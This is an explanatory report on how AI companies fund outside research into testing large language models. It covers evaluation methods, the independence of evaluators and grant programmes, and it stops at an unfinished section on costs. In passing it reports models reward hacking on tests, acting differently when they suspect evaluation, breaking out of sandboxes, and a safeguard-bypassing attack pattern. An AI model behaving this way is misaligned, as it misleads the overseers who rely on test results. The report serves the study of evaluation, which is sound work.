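# How AI companies can sponsor independent research on testing large language models

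## What is evaluation research, and what makes it independent?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write computer code and, with the right supporting software, carry out long tasks on a computer. An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that a developer adds to prevent misuse. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test their models before release. If tests show that a model is very capable at hacking, the developer may make it refuse certain requests from the general public; if the model lies or does things nobody asked it to do, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

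Evaluation research is inventing tests for large language models and finding out whether those tests measure what they are supposed to. AI companies do a good deal of this research themselves. They also sponsor outsiders to do it by giving them money, computing credits or access to models, so it is fair to ask how independent the outsiders' results are.

### From a task to a line in a system card

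Suppose a team of researchers wants to know whether a model can break into a badly protected computer. They set up a practice machine with a known weakness and hide a short string of characters, the "flag", in a file that only an intruder could open. The model's task is to report the flag. Security specialists call this a capture-the-flag challenge. One challenge proves little, so the team writes 200. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says the institute uses such challenges extensively because they suit many skills and levels of difficulty and a computer can score them.

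A language model by itself only produces text. Before it can attack anything, the team has to build a harness, made up of the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let the model carry out the task. Here the harness passes the model's commands to the practice machine, returns the machine's output, keeps a record of earlier steps and lets the model retry after an error. The harness affects the score. OpenAI noted in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that a model may finish a long task in a harness with memory and retries but never finish it in a simpler one. The score also depends on how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the team lets the model use. When the AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a test on simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget.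 A score therefore describes the model under one harness and one token budget, not the limit of what the model can do.

The team must also decide how much effort to put into drawing out the strongest performance, or the worst behaviour, that a model can show. This effort is called elicitation. Testers reword the instructions, adjust settings, add tools, and perhaps train the model further on similar problems. They may need the developer to switch off the safeguards, since a model that refuses to hack scores zero regardless of its skill. With too little elicitation, the team will underestimate the model. The team can also overestimate the model if it keeps adjusting its harness to the same 200 challenges until the harness fits only those challenges.

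The usual remedy is to split the tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests this split as a starting point in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): a handful of tasks for experiments by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the testers leave alone until the final run. The team might use 4, 150 and 46 tasks, respectively.

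Scoring is easy here because the model either reports the flag or doesn't. (For open-ended answers, evaluators often have a second language model grade against an expert's rubric, and they then need to check that grader against human judges.) The team still has to choose how many attempts to allow. If the model has a 20% chance of solving a certain challenge on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. Both numbers are correct, but a patient attacker would care more about the 89%. Suppose the team allows one attempt per challenge and the model solves 23 of the 46. Its score is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 64%, so a rival model that scored 58% might be no better.

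The model's 50% score may partly reflect memory or search. If somebody has posted solutions to a dozen of the challenges online, the model may have been trained on them or looked them up during the test. This distortion is called contamination. The best protection against it is a held-out set, a group of test items that the evaluators keep from the developer so that they can check the developer's results on unseen material. The team kept 46 challenges out of its own tuning, but they will not serve as a held-out set if the team puts all 200 on its website, because any developer could then train on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme in July 2026 to test models on data that their developers have not seen. Keeping the items secret takes some cooperation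 from developers. An outsider who runs a test through the developer's own servers is sending the developer the questions, so the AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies will not log them.

The team should also read the transcripts. A model can find the flag in a leftover solution file and score the point without breaking in, which evaluators call reward hacking. METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task (in human working time) an AI model can complete, initially put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking, by OpenAI's account. A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when the task looks like a test. Suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in the output of the two versions of Anthropic's newest model than in that of any other recent Claude model,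 and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

The evaluation method consists of the tasks, harness, budget, scoring and validity checks. Most readers see very little of it. At release, the result becomes a line in a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. The team's line might be "solved 50% of 46 unseen intrusion challenges". Real ones are often vaguer. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's rate of harmless responses to single requests was "slightly lower" than its predecessor's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. The summary covers outside testing of the model's ability to do AI research in one sentence, reporting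 that the findings agreed with Anthropic's own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the work of two outside evaluators, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

### Method research, model assessment and company audit

A company that pays outsiders for "evaluation" may be buying any of three things.

Method research produces a new test, or a better way of running or interpreting one. The 200 challenges count as method research if the team aims to create a test that others can use on any model. A NIST statistical study also counts, because it demonstrated a more precise way of stating the uncertainty of scores. NIST used data from 22 models on three common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) only to illustrate the technique.

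A model assessment is a judgment about one model, usually made under a release deadline. The AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

An audit examines the company as well as its models, including how it makes decisions about safety, how well it protects its models against theft, and what it does with systems that only its own staff use. The capture-the-flag score, even if sound, does not show whether a thief could copy the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The paper argues that testing models in isolation cannot replace this, since a model can do harm without leaving the company.

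This report is about method research. Assessments and audits matter to it mainly because most of the public argument about payment and independence has been about them, and people easily apply conclusions about one kind of work to another. The terms are also used inconsistently. OpenAI uses "evaluation" for a single test within a broader assessment. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses properties of models, systems or the organisations that run them. The International Network uses it for a set of tasks, but notes that others call this a benchmark and reserve "evaluation" for the whole exercise. When executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", apparently treating the two as interchangeable.

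The same organisations also do more than one of these jobs. Gray Swan, a start-up, publishes comparisons of how often different companies' models resort to reward hacking, and has also developed 12 new safety tests with the chipmaker Nvidia, which makes models too. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Nvidia's models were among the worst performers in the reward-hacking comparison, so there is no obvious sign of favour, but readers would have to judge Gray Swan's independence from Nvidia separately for each piece of work.

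In practice, an assessor often has only a week or two with an unreleased model. The AI Security Institute therefore designs and reviews its tests before the model arrives, which amounts to doing the method research first. Researchers who only want to develop a test can frequently use models that are already on the market, take as long as they need and let others repeat the work. They can therefore be more independent than assessors, if the terms of their funding allow it.

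### Five questions about independence

Research is usually called "independent" if someone outside the company did it, but its independence also depends on five questions: who pays, who chooses the research question, who chooses the researcher, who controls access to the model, and who decides what the researchers may publish. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* described three of these matters, funding, access and reporting structure, as unsettled in October 2026, when outside evaluators were suddenly in demand. The other two apply to research on methods, where someone also chooses what to study and who studies it.

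Benefits other than fees can also affect an evaluator's independence. NPR reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff apart from free use of their products, and that it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add slower influences: heavy reliance on repeat contracts from one company, shares in it, and the prospect of a job there.

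The choice of research question deserves separate attention because a sponsor that has already steered the work away from awkward topics has no need to interfere with the results. The same issue arises on a smaller scale whenever a company supplies the test items. When the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber queries it used. The result was unwelcome for OpenAI, but OpenAI had provided the queries, so the finding cannot show what a different selection would have revealed.

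A company can also exert control less visibly, by choosing researchers whose approach suits it, without asking anyone for a particular answer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own outside reviewers. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's first is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the adoption of its AI tools.

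Access is a problem for some studies but not others. Some tests need only a model that anyone can rent or download. Others need a version without safeguards, or records of the model's intermediate reasoning, which only the developer can provide. The developer may also provide access for too short a time to be of much use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed to five business days of access to GPT-6 Astra but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more business days.

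Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Whether this is reasonable depends on who defines "confidential", because what a company regards as a trade secret can overlap with what readers need to judge the risk.

Two hypothetical cases show how the answers can differ. In one, a university team studies how to detect contamination. In the other, a small laboratory builds a test for sabotage by AI models and needs an unreleased model to try it on.

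| Question | University team | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | An AI company, through a grant | A charitable foundation |
| Who chooses the research question? | The team | The laboratory |
| Who chooses the researcher? | A panel of outside academics | The foundation |
| Who controls access to the model? | Nobody; the team uses models that anyone can download | The AI company, which can withdraw it at any time |
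| Who decides what the researchers may publish? | The team | The AI company, which must approve the text |

A laboratory that takes no company money can still be less free to publish than a university team with a company grant. Suppose both find something embarrassing to the company. The university team can publish the next morning, but the laboratory has to ask permission and may lose access to the model if it argues. Its outside funding doesn't protect it from that pressure. The university team may still want a second grant, and people who hope for a renewal can soften a conclusion without being asked. An outsider would then find no contract clause or redaction to show that this had happened.

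## Why would an AI company pay outsiders to develop tests?

The university team in the last example could give its method for detecting contamination to every AI developer, and the company that funded the grant would benefit no more than its competitors. Regulators and customers would also benefit, since they could trust published scores a little more. Economists would therefore expect companies to pay for less of this research than society needs. Companies still fund some of it, partly for practical reasons and partly because sponsorship brings them benefits that competitors don't share.

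### The public-good argument

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a benchmark is a public good once it has become a public standard, because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily stop others from using it. Whoever builds the benchmark pays for the experts, checks and computing, while much of the benefit goes to rival developers, regulators, buyers and the public.

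Their formal version compares two decisions about how much to invest. Let $I$ be the investment in a benchmark, $C(I)$ what that investment costs, $B$ the benchmark's validity (how well its scores reflect real ability) and $V(B)$ the value of that validity to society. A planner acting for everyone would keep investing until a little more investment cost as much as it was worth. A private producer does the same sum but receives only a fraction $\alpha$ of the value, so it stops when

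$$\alpha V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I).$$

The left side is the producer's gain from a little more investment, and the right side is the extra cost. Because $\alpha$ is less than 1, the producer stops investing too early. Suppose spending $I$ million dollars on a test brings benefits worth $4\sqrt{I}$ million. Society would gain most if someone spent $4 million. A company that captures a quarter of the benefits would spend $250,000. A different benefit curve would change the size of the gap, but the company would still spend too little.

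The argument depends on how far below 1 the fraction $\alpha$ is, and this must differ a lot between tests. A company that tests how well its model writes software recovers much of the value, because it can use the results to improve a product and sell more of it. A test of whether a model would help a stranger grow a dangerous virus mostly protects people who will never be the company's customers, so the public-good argument is much stronger for that test. *What’s the deal with evals*, an online forum post, similarly argues that a philanthropist who funds a test is doing AI companies' work for them unless there is an especially strong case that the companies would not have built it anyway.

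There is some evidence that companies neglect tests with little commercial value. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from outsiders for tests of social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on some subjects, including environmental impact, it was declining. Outsiders covered more. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, so this is better evidence about what they disclose than about what they spend.

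None of this explains why the money should go to outsiders. A company could also build the test itself and give it away.

### Scarce experts and short-lived tests

One reason to go outside is that good tests are hard to write and soon wear out. If ten models all answer a question correctly, the question is useless for ranking them, and so is a question that they all get wrong. Esposito and Zhang write the usefulness of a question, which they call its discriminating power, as

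$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z),$$

where $\theta$ is the question's difficulty and $c$ is the ability of the best current models. The function $\phi$ is highest when the two are equal. The term $z$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which models or their developers already know the question, through contamination or through tuning to the benchmark. A question with a $z$ of 0.8 has only a fifth of the power it would otherwise have. Even without any leak, old questions lose their value as $c$ rises. Models exceeded human performance on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, within eighteen months of its introduction.

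Replacement questions have to be harder than the ones they replace, and fewer people can write them. The writer needs to know the subject well, know how models tend to fail, and often agree on the right answer with other experts. Esposito and Zhang looked at pay on micro1, a platform that supplies lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals for AI training and evaluation work. On average, they earned 15–25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter, after adjustment for field, credentials and experience. These figures are consistent with a scarcity of such experts, although micro1 sells this kind of labour and the data cover much besides writing tests.

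A developer may need a virologist for two months and then a specialist in contract law for three weeks. Hiring both permanently makes little sense when a university or a biosecurity laboratory already employs them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, says that how a developer uses outsiders should depend partly on the expertise it has in-house. The Forum adds that in highly specialised or classified fields, the developer may lack the data as well as the expertise. The Forum is discussing assessments of particular models, but a company that lacks the expertise to judge a biology test would probably struggle to develop one too.

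Outsiders can also protect a company from confirming its own assumptions. Engineers who have built a filter against hacking requests will tend to test it with the kinds of request they had in mind when they built it. Someone who has never seen the design may try something else, although the company's own staff know the system far better than any outsider. This protection works only if outsiders are free to design their own tests. A contractor who writes 500 questions to the company's specification adds labour and expertise, but the questions will miss what the company overlooked.

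### What the sponsor gains for itself

Credibility is the most obvious benefit to the company. OpenAI describes third-party evaluations as additional evidence for its claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, and readers have reason to trust that evidence more than OpenAI's own. The AI Security Institute says outside evaluations are legitimate because they are free of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. A company that chooses the risks itself should therefore gain less credibility from sponsoring the tests.

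Even an alarming result can be good publicity, because a model that seems dangerously good at hacking also seems very capable. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that developers have used somewhat frightening results to their advantage by choosing whom to give access and what to feature in system cards. Leicht warns that people may get used to such results and begin to suspect the evaluators of helping with the marketing.

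A sponsor may also want to influence what the whole industry measures. Dave, Truong and colleagues point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) that benchmark scores steer research, help buyers choose between models, and plausibly affect where investors put their money and which failures regulators look for. In their computer simulation of this market, the benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than customers' needs justified, so a developer that followed the scores invested in the wrong mix of abilities. The researchers set the customers' needs by hand and offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so it cannot show how large the effect is in reality.

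A company whose model is strong at coding would profit if everyone compared models on coding. Esposito and Zhang put this into their model by letting company $i$ spend effort $\ell_i$ to change the weight of question $j$ in the final score:

$$\omega_j = \omega_j^0 + \lambda \ell_i a_{ij}.$$

Here $\omega_j^0$ is the weight without interference, $a_{ij}$ indicates whether the question favours the company, and $\lambda$ measures how open the design process is to influence. The company would rarely need to change the weights, because leaving awkward subjects out of the test could have the same effect. The gain from interfering rises with $\lambda$ and with how much money or regulatory approval depends on the score. This gives a sponsor a motive to interfere, but it doesn't show that any particular sponsor has done so.

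Regulation gives companies another reason to pay. As Dave and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires standardised testing of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and several developers have tied their release decisions to thresholds of dangerous capability. Those developers need tests that serve both purposes. A company that pays for a test can start running it before a rule requires it, and will have a head start on competitors if a regulator adopts that test as the standard.

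A company has a reason to leave the researchers it funds alone if it wants credibility, and a reason to interfere if it wants influence. People outside the company usually can't tell which motive mattered more, but they can often find out who wrote the research questions.

### Who develops and pays for tests now

Companies still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The remaining 166 or so average slightly more than two per system card. The same outside evaluators often appear in different developers' cards, and some receive funding from developers they help evaluate.

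The outside evaluators get their money from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Funding was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders chose evaluators at random. A change of policy at one or two foundations could therefore hurt several evaluators at once, though concentrated funding is not necessarily biased.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss any payment that neither side disclosed, and company money could play a larger role than it shows. The 68% is also an imperfect measure of who invents tests, because a company's staff may run a benchmark that a university wrote, and a simple count weighs a short quiz the same as a month of expert work.

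Philanthropists have paid for much of the research on testing methods. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, funded benchmarks through an open call. Government institutes in Britain and the United States used several of them, including LAB-Bench (biology) and Cybench (cybersecurity), to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Anthropic and OpenAI benefited from tests that somebody else had paid for, as one would expect if tests are a public good. Founders Pledge, which channels donations from entrepreneurs, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month effort to test models for manipulation on behalf of the EU AI Office, which needed the results before its new enforcement powers took effect.

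Koivula and Tlaie say philanthropic support is too unpredictable and too small to sustain a large, stable field of outside evaluators. Company money fills part of the gap. In 2024, for example, Anthropic announced an initiative to fund tests developed by third parties.

### Which tests should outsiders develop?

Some tests suit outsiders better than others. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a University of Oxford memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), distinguishes four approaches and proposes a way for governments to divide up the work.

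| Who develops the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government AI institute | Security, independence, access to classified information | High cost; does little to build up other test developers |
| A government AI institute together with experts under contract | Specialised expertise, easier oversight, access to classified information | High cost; coordination takes effort |
| Third parties with grants from a government institute or an AI company | Builds up the field, allows replication, leaves room for experiments | Less quality control and less public accountability |
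| The AI company itself | High expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest; less quality control |

Sponsored research belongs in the third row, which groups government grants with company grants. This grouping is the weakest part of the scheme for this report's purposes, because an AI company that funds tests of AI models has a conflict of interest that a government institute lacks. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the memo that third parties can be less impartial when they depend on AI companies for business.

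To decide between the approaches, they refer to nine criteria in their abstract but number eight in the text. Four concern the risk:

- how specialised the necessary subject knowledge is
- whether the work involves classified information
- how urgent the test is
- how well the incentives of the people developing the test match the aim of preventing the harm.

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it requires
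- how much it costs to develop
- how much technical skill it takes
- how easily others can verify that it works.

To choose who should develop a test, decision-makers first rule out anyone without the necessary skills, clearance, access or money. They then ask which remaining candidates would be fastest, and which are independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, they also ask whether a public body would notice if the test did not work, and how long that would take.

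One of the memo's examples is a test of whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon by supplying public information. A suitable method is a human-uplift study, in which researchers measure how much a model helps people with a task a weapon-maker would have to perform. The researchers need no classified information or unusual access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues also expect the study to cost fairly little because it involves no long technical development, though this seems optimistic if the participants have to work in a real laboratory. The researchers do need expertise in biosecurity, which few people have. Specialist nonprofits, some universities, government institutes and AI companies could all pass the first step.

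In the second step, the scale of the possible harm is a reason to want independence. There are also many ways a model might help, and nobody is sure which matter most, so it makes sense for several groups to work on the problem. The memo concludes that public bodies should fund several third parties, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop some tests whose quality others can verify. If the test concerned detailed instructions for advanced weapons, and required classified data and extensive access to the model, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to a government institute.

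It is harder to say whether a company could replace the government as funder in the first version of the example. The framework has no rule for trading independence against speed, and Thurnherr and colleagues say it is not detailed enough to serve as an algorithm. They do suggest a compromise in which a public body negotiates with AI companies on the third parties' behalf, for example over model access, so that the third parties depend less on company contracts.

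### Does sponsorship steer researchers?

A sponsor's choice of questions can distort a whole field as well as a single study. Suppose a company funds a hundred sound studies of whether models help amateurs make weapons, and none of whether its own chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. Researchers will learn far more about the weapons risk than about dependence. They will also choose doctoral students and write proposals to fit the subjects that attract money.

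*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that the leading companies choose and pay for their own evaluations, which gives the evaluators a reason to be lenient. As a remedy, the paper proposes the principle that "those who pay for evaluations do not control them". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) defines independent evaluation as free from undue influence by both the developers under assessment and the organisations that provide the infrastructure. A team that runs on free cloud credits may avoid tests that the credits don't cover, even if the provider never asks it to.

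Defenders of sponsorship can reply that without company funding there would often be no study. They can add that a company's priorities may be well informed, since its staff know what the next model can do before anyone else does. The first argument is weakened by the scarcity of experts, because a company's grant may draw them away from other research. Little research on other dangers is lost if a grant for weapons research takes a virologist away from teaching. But if it takes her away from a foundation's project on a danger the company would rather ignore, the company has changed the research agenda without mentioning that danger to anyone.

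Researchers can also set their own terms. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says on its *Support us* page that it aims to charge partners at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise them, and that it reinvests any profit, mainly in its public research. It also commits to disclosing sponsorships and data-access agreements with industry, and reports that it holds semiconductor and AI stocks. The pricing rule helps limit sponsors' influence over what gets studied, because profit from paid projects can fund work that no company asked for. Disclosure helps readers spot patterns in what a sponsor funds, but it doesn't make up for studies that were never done.

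The objection that company money steers research is therefore stronger against a field funded mainly by companies than against any single grant. A company can spend heavily on the subjects it prefers without doing much harm if foundations and governments fund the neglected ones. They may not, because philanthropic money is unreliable and public money has its own limits.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

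Some critics object to today's testing, whoever pays for it. They believe it lets a company build and sell what it likes until somebody shows that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that the model is safe. They think even excellent evaluation research does harm under these conditions, because it makes the companies look responsible and takes talent and attention away from the campaign for stricter rules.

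The AI Security Institute accepts that evaluations cannot provide confident assurance that a system is safe. If a model behaves well in all of 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 1% of cases, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. But a 1% rate would mean 10,000 incidents in a million uses. The estimate also assumes that real uses resemble the trials, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. Tests can therefore show that a model is dangerous but cannot fully show that it is safe, and under the present rules the company usually gets the benefit of the remaining doubt.

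Even if AI developers had to prove that their models were safe, they would still need tests to do it. Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. The 1962 requirement relied on controlled trials, a method that medical researchers had already developed. Legislators who want to put the burden of proof on AI developers will likewise have to specify what counts as proof, which will be easier if sound methods and experienced evaluators already exist. Some testing is already mandatory under the EU's AI Act.

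This reply is convincing for research on methods, which can serve either system, but it does not show that testing does much good in the meantime. The critics are right that the public gains little protection if nothing happens after a bad result. They are also right that a system in which developers prove safety would need different research from much of what sponsors fund now. Besides developing tests that catch dangerous abilities, researchers would have to find out how strongly a clean result indicates safety, for instance by measuring how often good behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use.

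Shifting the burden of proof to developers would also worsen the conflict of interest. By Esposito and Zhang's reasoning, a company has more to gain from shaping a test when more depends on the score, especially if it needs a good score for permission to sell its product. A developer that had to prove its models were safe would therefore have a strong incentive to sponsor tests they could pass.

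## In what ways can a company pay for evaluation research?

A company can award grants through a competition, commission a test to its own specifications, pay an evaluator's invoices, or provide computing credits instead of money. It can also contribute to a fund that others manage, or buy part of an evaluation firm. These arrangements differ in how much say the company has over who does the work and who owns the test.

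### Open grant calls

In an open call, a company announces the subjects it wants to fund, researchers propose projects, and the company chooses the winners. The winners normally keep what they create. Open calls suit work that nobody can specify in advance, such as finding a way to measure something that has no accepted test.

Anthropic launched a broad call of this kind on 1 July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024). The announcement, Anthropic's *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, named three priority areas:

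- **Tests for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels**, the scale that determines how strictly the company must secure a model. These tests covered hacking, weapons of mass destruction, autonomous operation, other threats to national security, manipulation, and models that deceive people in pursuit of goals of their own.
- **Measures of advanced abilities and of safety in general.** Anthropic wanted tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students. It also wanted tests in more languages, better checks on the filters that detect harmful output, and studies of social effects such as bias and emotional dependence.
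- **Tools for making tests.** One example was software that would let a subject expert build a test without programming. Others were datasets for checking whether a model grades answers reliably, and trials comparing people who have a model with people who don't, eventually with thousands of participants.

The call also listed ten principles of a good evaluation. A test should be difficult, stay out of the training data, run efficiently on existing systems, and ideally contain many tasks. Anthropic preferred 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to 100, but would still consider a small test of high quality. Subject experts should write or review the test. It should go beyond multiple choice, compare models with human experts, and come with enough documentation for others to reproduce it. Designers should start with one to five questions and read the model's transcripts before they write more. The last principle,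 probably the hardest to satisfy, is that a high score on a safety test should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic admitted that when models had scored highly in the past, experts had mostly decided that this version of the test didn't give them enough reason to worry.

Anthropic reviewed proposals as they arrived and offered different kinds of funding depending on the project's stage. It also promised grantees direct contact with its specialists, including the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models. Anthropic's staff had made many of the usual mistakes, so their advice could save an outsider months. But a test they help shape is more likely to reflect their assumptions.

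It is hard to say what the initiative achieved. The announcement still invited proposals in October 2026, but it gives no amounts and names no grantees. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted at the launch that Anthropic had not said clearly how it would share the results with the industry. The call is a good record of what Anthropic wanted to measure in 2024 but very weak evidence about what sponsorship produces.

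In 2026, Anthropic offered $5 million for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. It also promised model access and technical support, and required grantees to publish their tests as open-source projects that any developer could use. Applications closed on 21 September. Vota (2026) reported in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* that grants would typically be $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams. Vota added that Anthropic would not veto or delay findings, and that grantees had to disclose the funding in everything they published. The suggested topics included harmful emotional dependence on chatbots, a subject a company might be expected to avoid.

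OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million in total and listed datasets, evaluations and scoring rubrics among the desired results. More than 1,000 applications arrived in under three weeks. Even at only $50,000 per grant, OpenAI could have funded just 40 projects, fewer than one in 25 applications. A panel of "internal researchers and experts" chose the recipients. With so many proposals to choose from, a panel can greatly influence what gets studied, even if it never asks researchers to change what they write.

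A later call shows how a grant's terms can favour the sponsor. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million, with up to $1 million per project, for research on how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. This is mostly research on effects rather than test methods, but OpenAI published the terms in unusual detail. Internal experts and advisers choose the projects and may prefer studies that involve ChatGPT. Their criteria include how well a project complements OpenAI's own research agenda and whether it can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable to providers of AI products". Grantees must send OpenAI an interim update and a final report. OpenAI strongly encourages publication but doesn't require it, so a grantee could meet this condition while reporting embarrassing findings only to OpenAI.

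The same call limits overhead, the institution's general costs such as buildings and administration, to 10% of a grant. An earlier call from Meta allowed overhead of up to 40% of project costs. A low cap leaves more of the money for research, but it favours institutions that can cover the remaining overhead from other income.

Meta's earlier call was for projects on Dynabench, a platform on which people write test items with a model in the loop. It offered university faculty four to eight awards of $15,000 to $55,000, under agreements with open-science terms. In August 2024 Meta opened a programme specifically for evaluating language models, the *Large Language Model (LLM) Evaluation Research Grant*. Only full-time faculty at institutions that award doctorates could apply (Meta, 2024), which excluded most of the nonprofits that now test models for developers. The research period was 12 months,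 and winners had to attend a workshop in London that October. Applicants could work on any model with a permissive licence, including those of Meta's competitors. This is an advantage over a preference for ChatGPT, because a test developed on one company's model may be too closely fitted to that model's behaviour.

### Commissioned work

When a company commissions work, it decides what it wants and then looks for someone to make it. OpenAI did this when it paid Epoch AI to produce problems for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A company generally expects to own the work it commissions, although the contract can leave the researchers some rights. Commissioning suits large jobs with a clear specification, such as writing 500 questions in organic chemistry.

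A company can also commission criticism of its own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review before the release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. To find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further, OpenAI's staff tried to do so themselves. Because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, OpenAI showed outside assessors its procedure and results over several weeks and collected their recommendations. It changed the final procedure in response, recorded which suggestions it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

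A review like this gives the public more evidence than a company's unsupported claim, and it costs far less than a second experiment. Its main limitation is that the reviewers see only the data the company generated to answer its own question. They can point out that an experiment is missing, but they can't run it.

OpenAI also brings in subject experts to test models. Before releasing GPT-5, it asked a panel to invent biological scenarios, work through them with a version of the model that didn't refuse requests, and score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. The experts supplied scenarios and judgments that OpenAI's staff could not have produced alone, but OpenAI designed the survey and decided how to use the answers.

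### Direct fees

A company can pay fees for an evaluator's time, usually to test a particular model. The company picks the evaluator, and their contract specifies who owns the work. Fees can also support research on testing methods, because an evaluator may develop a new test during a paid assessment.

OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline it because of their organisational philosophy. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, is presumably one of them. Compensation can be money, API credits (prepaid use of the company's models through its programming interface) or both. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but assessors may still want to please it in the hope of another contract.

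Anthropic also pays fees. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that the company would pay Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better. A day earlier, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that embedded evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings and have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools, so it would fail the second condition if that business is significant.

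Some evaluators publish limits on the funding they will accept. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows the nonprofit to take money from AI developers, including fees for evaluations, but rules out funding that would give the funder editorial control or forbid any line of research. Transluce also discloses the proportion of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. In 2025 it received nothing from the companies, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Such a gift gives the donor's employer no formal say, though a nonprofit may still hesitate to annoy a group of people who provide a third of its budget.

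### What evaluation research costs

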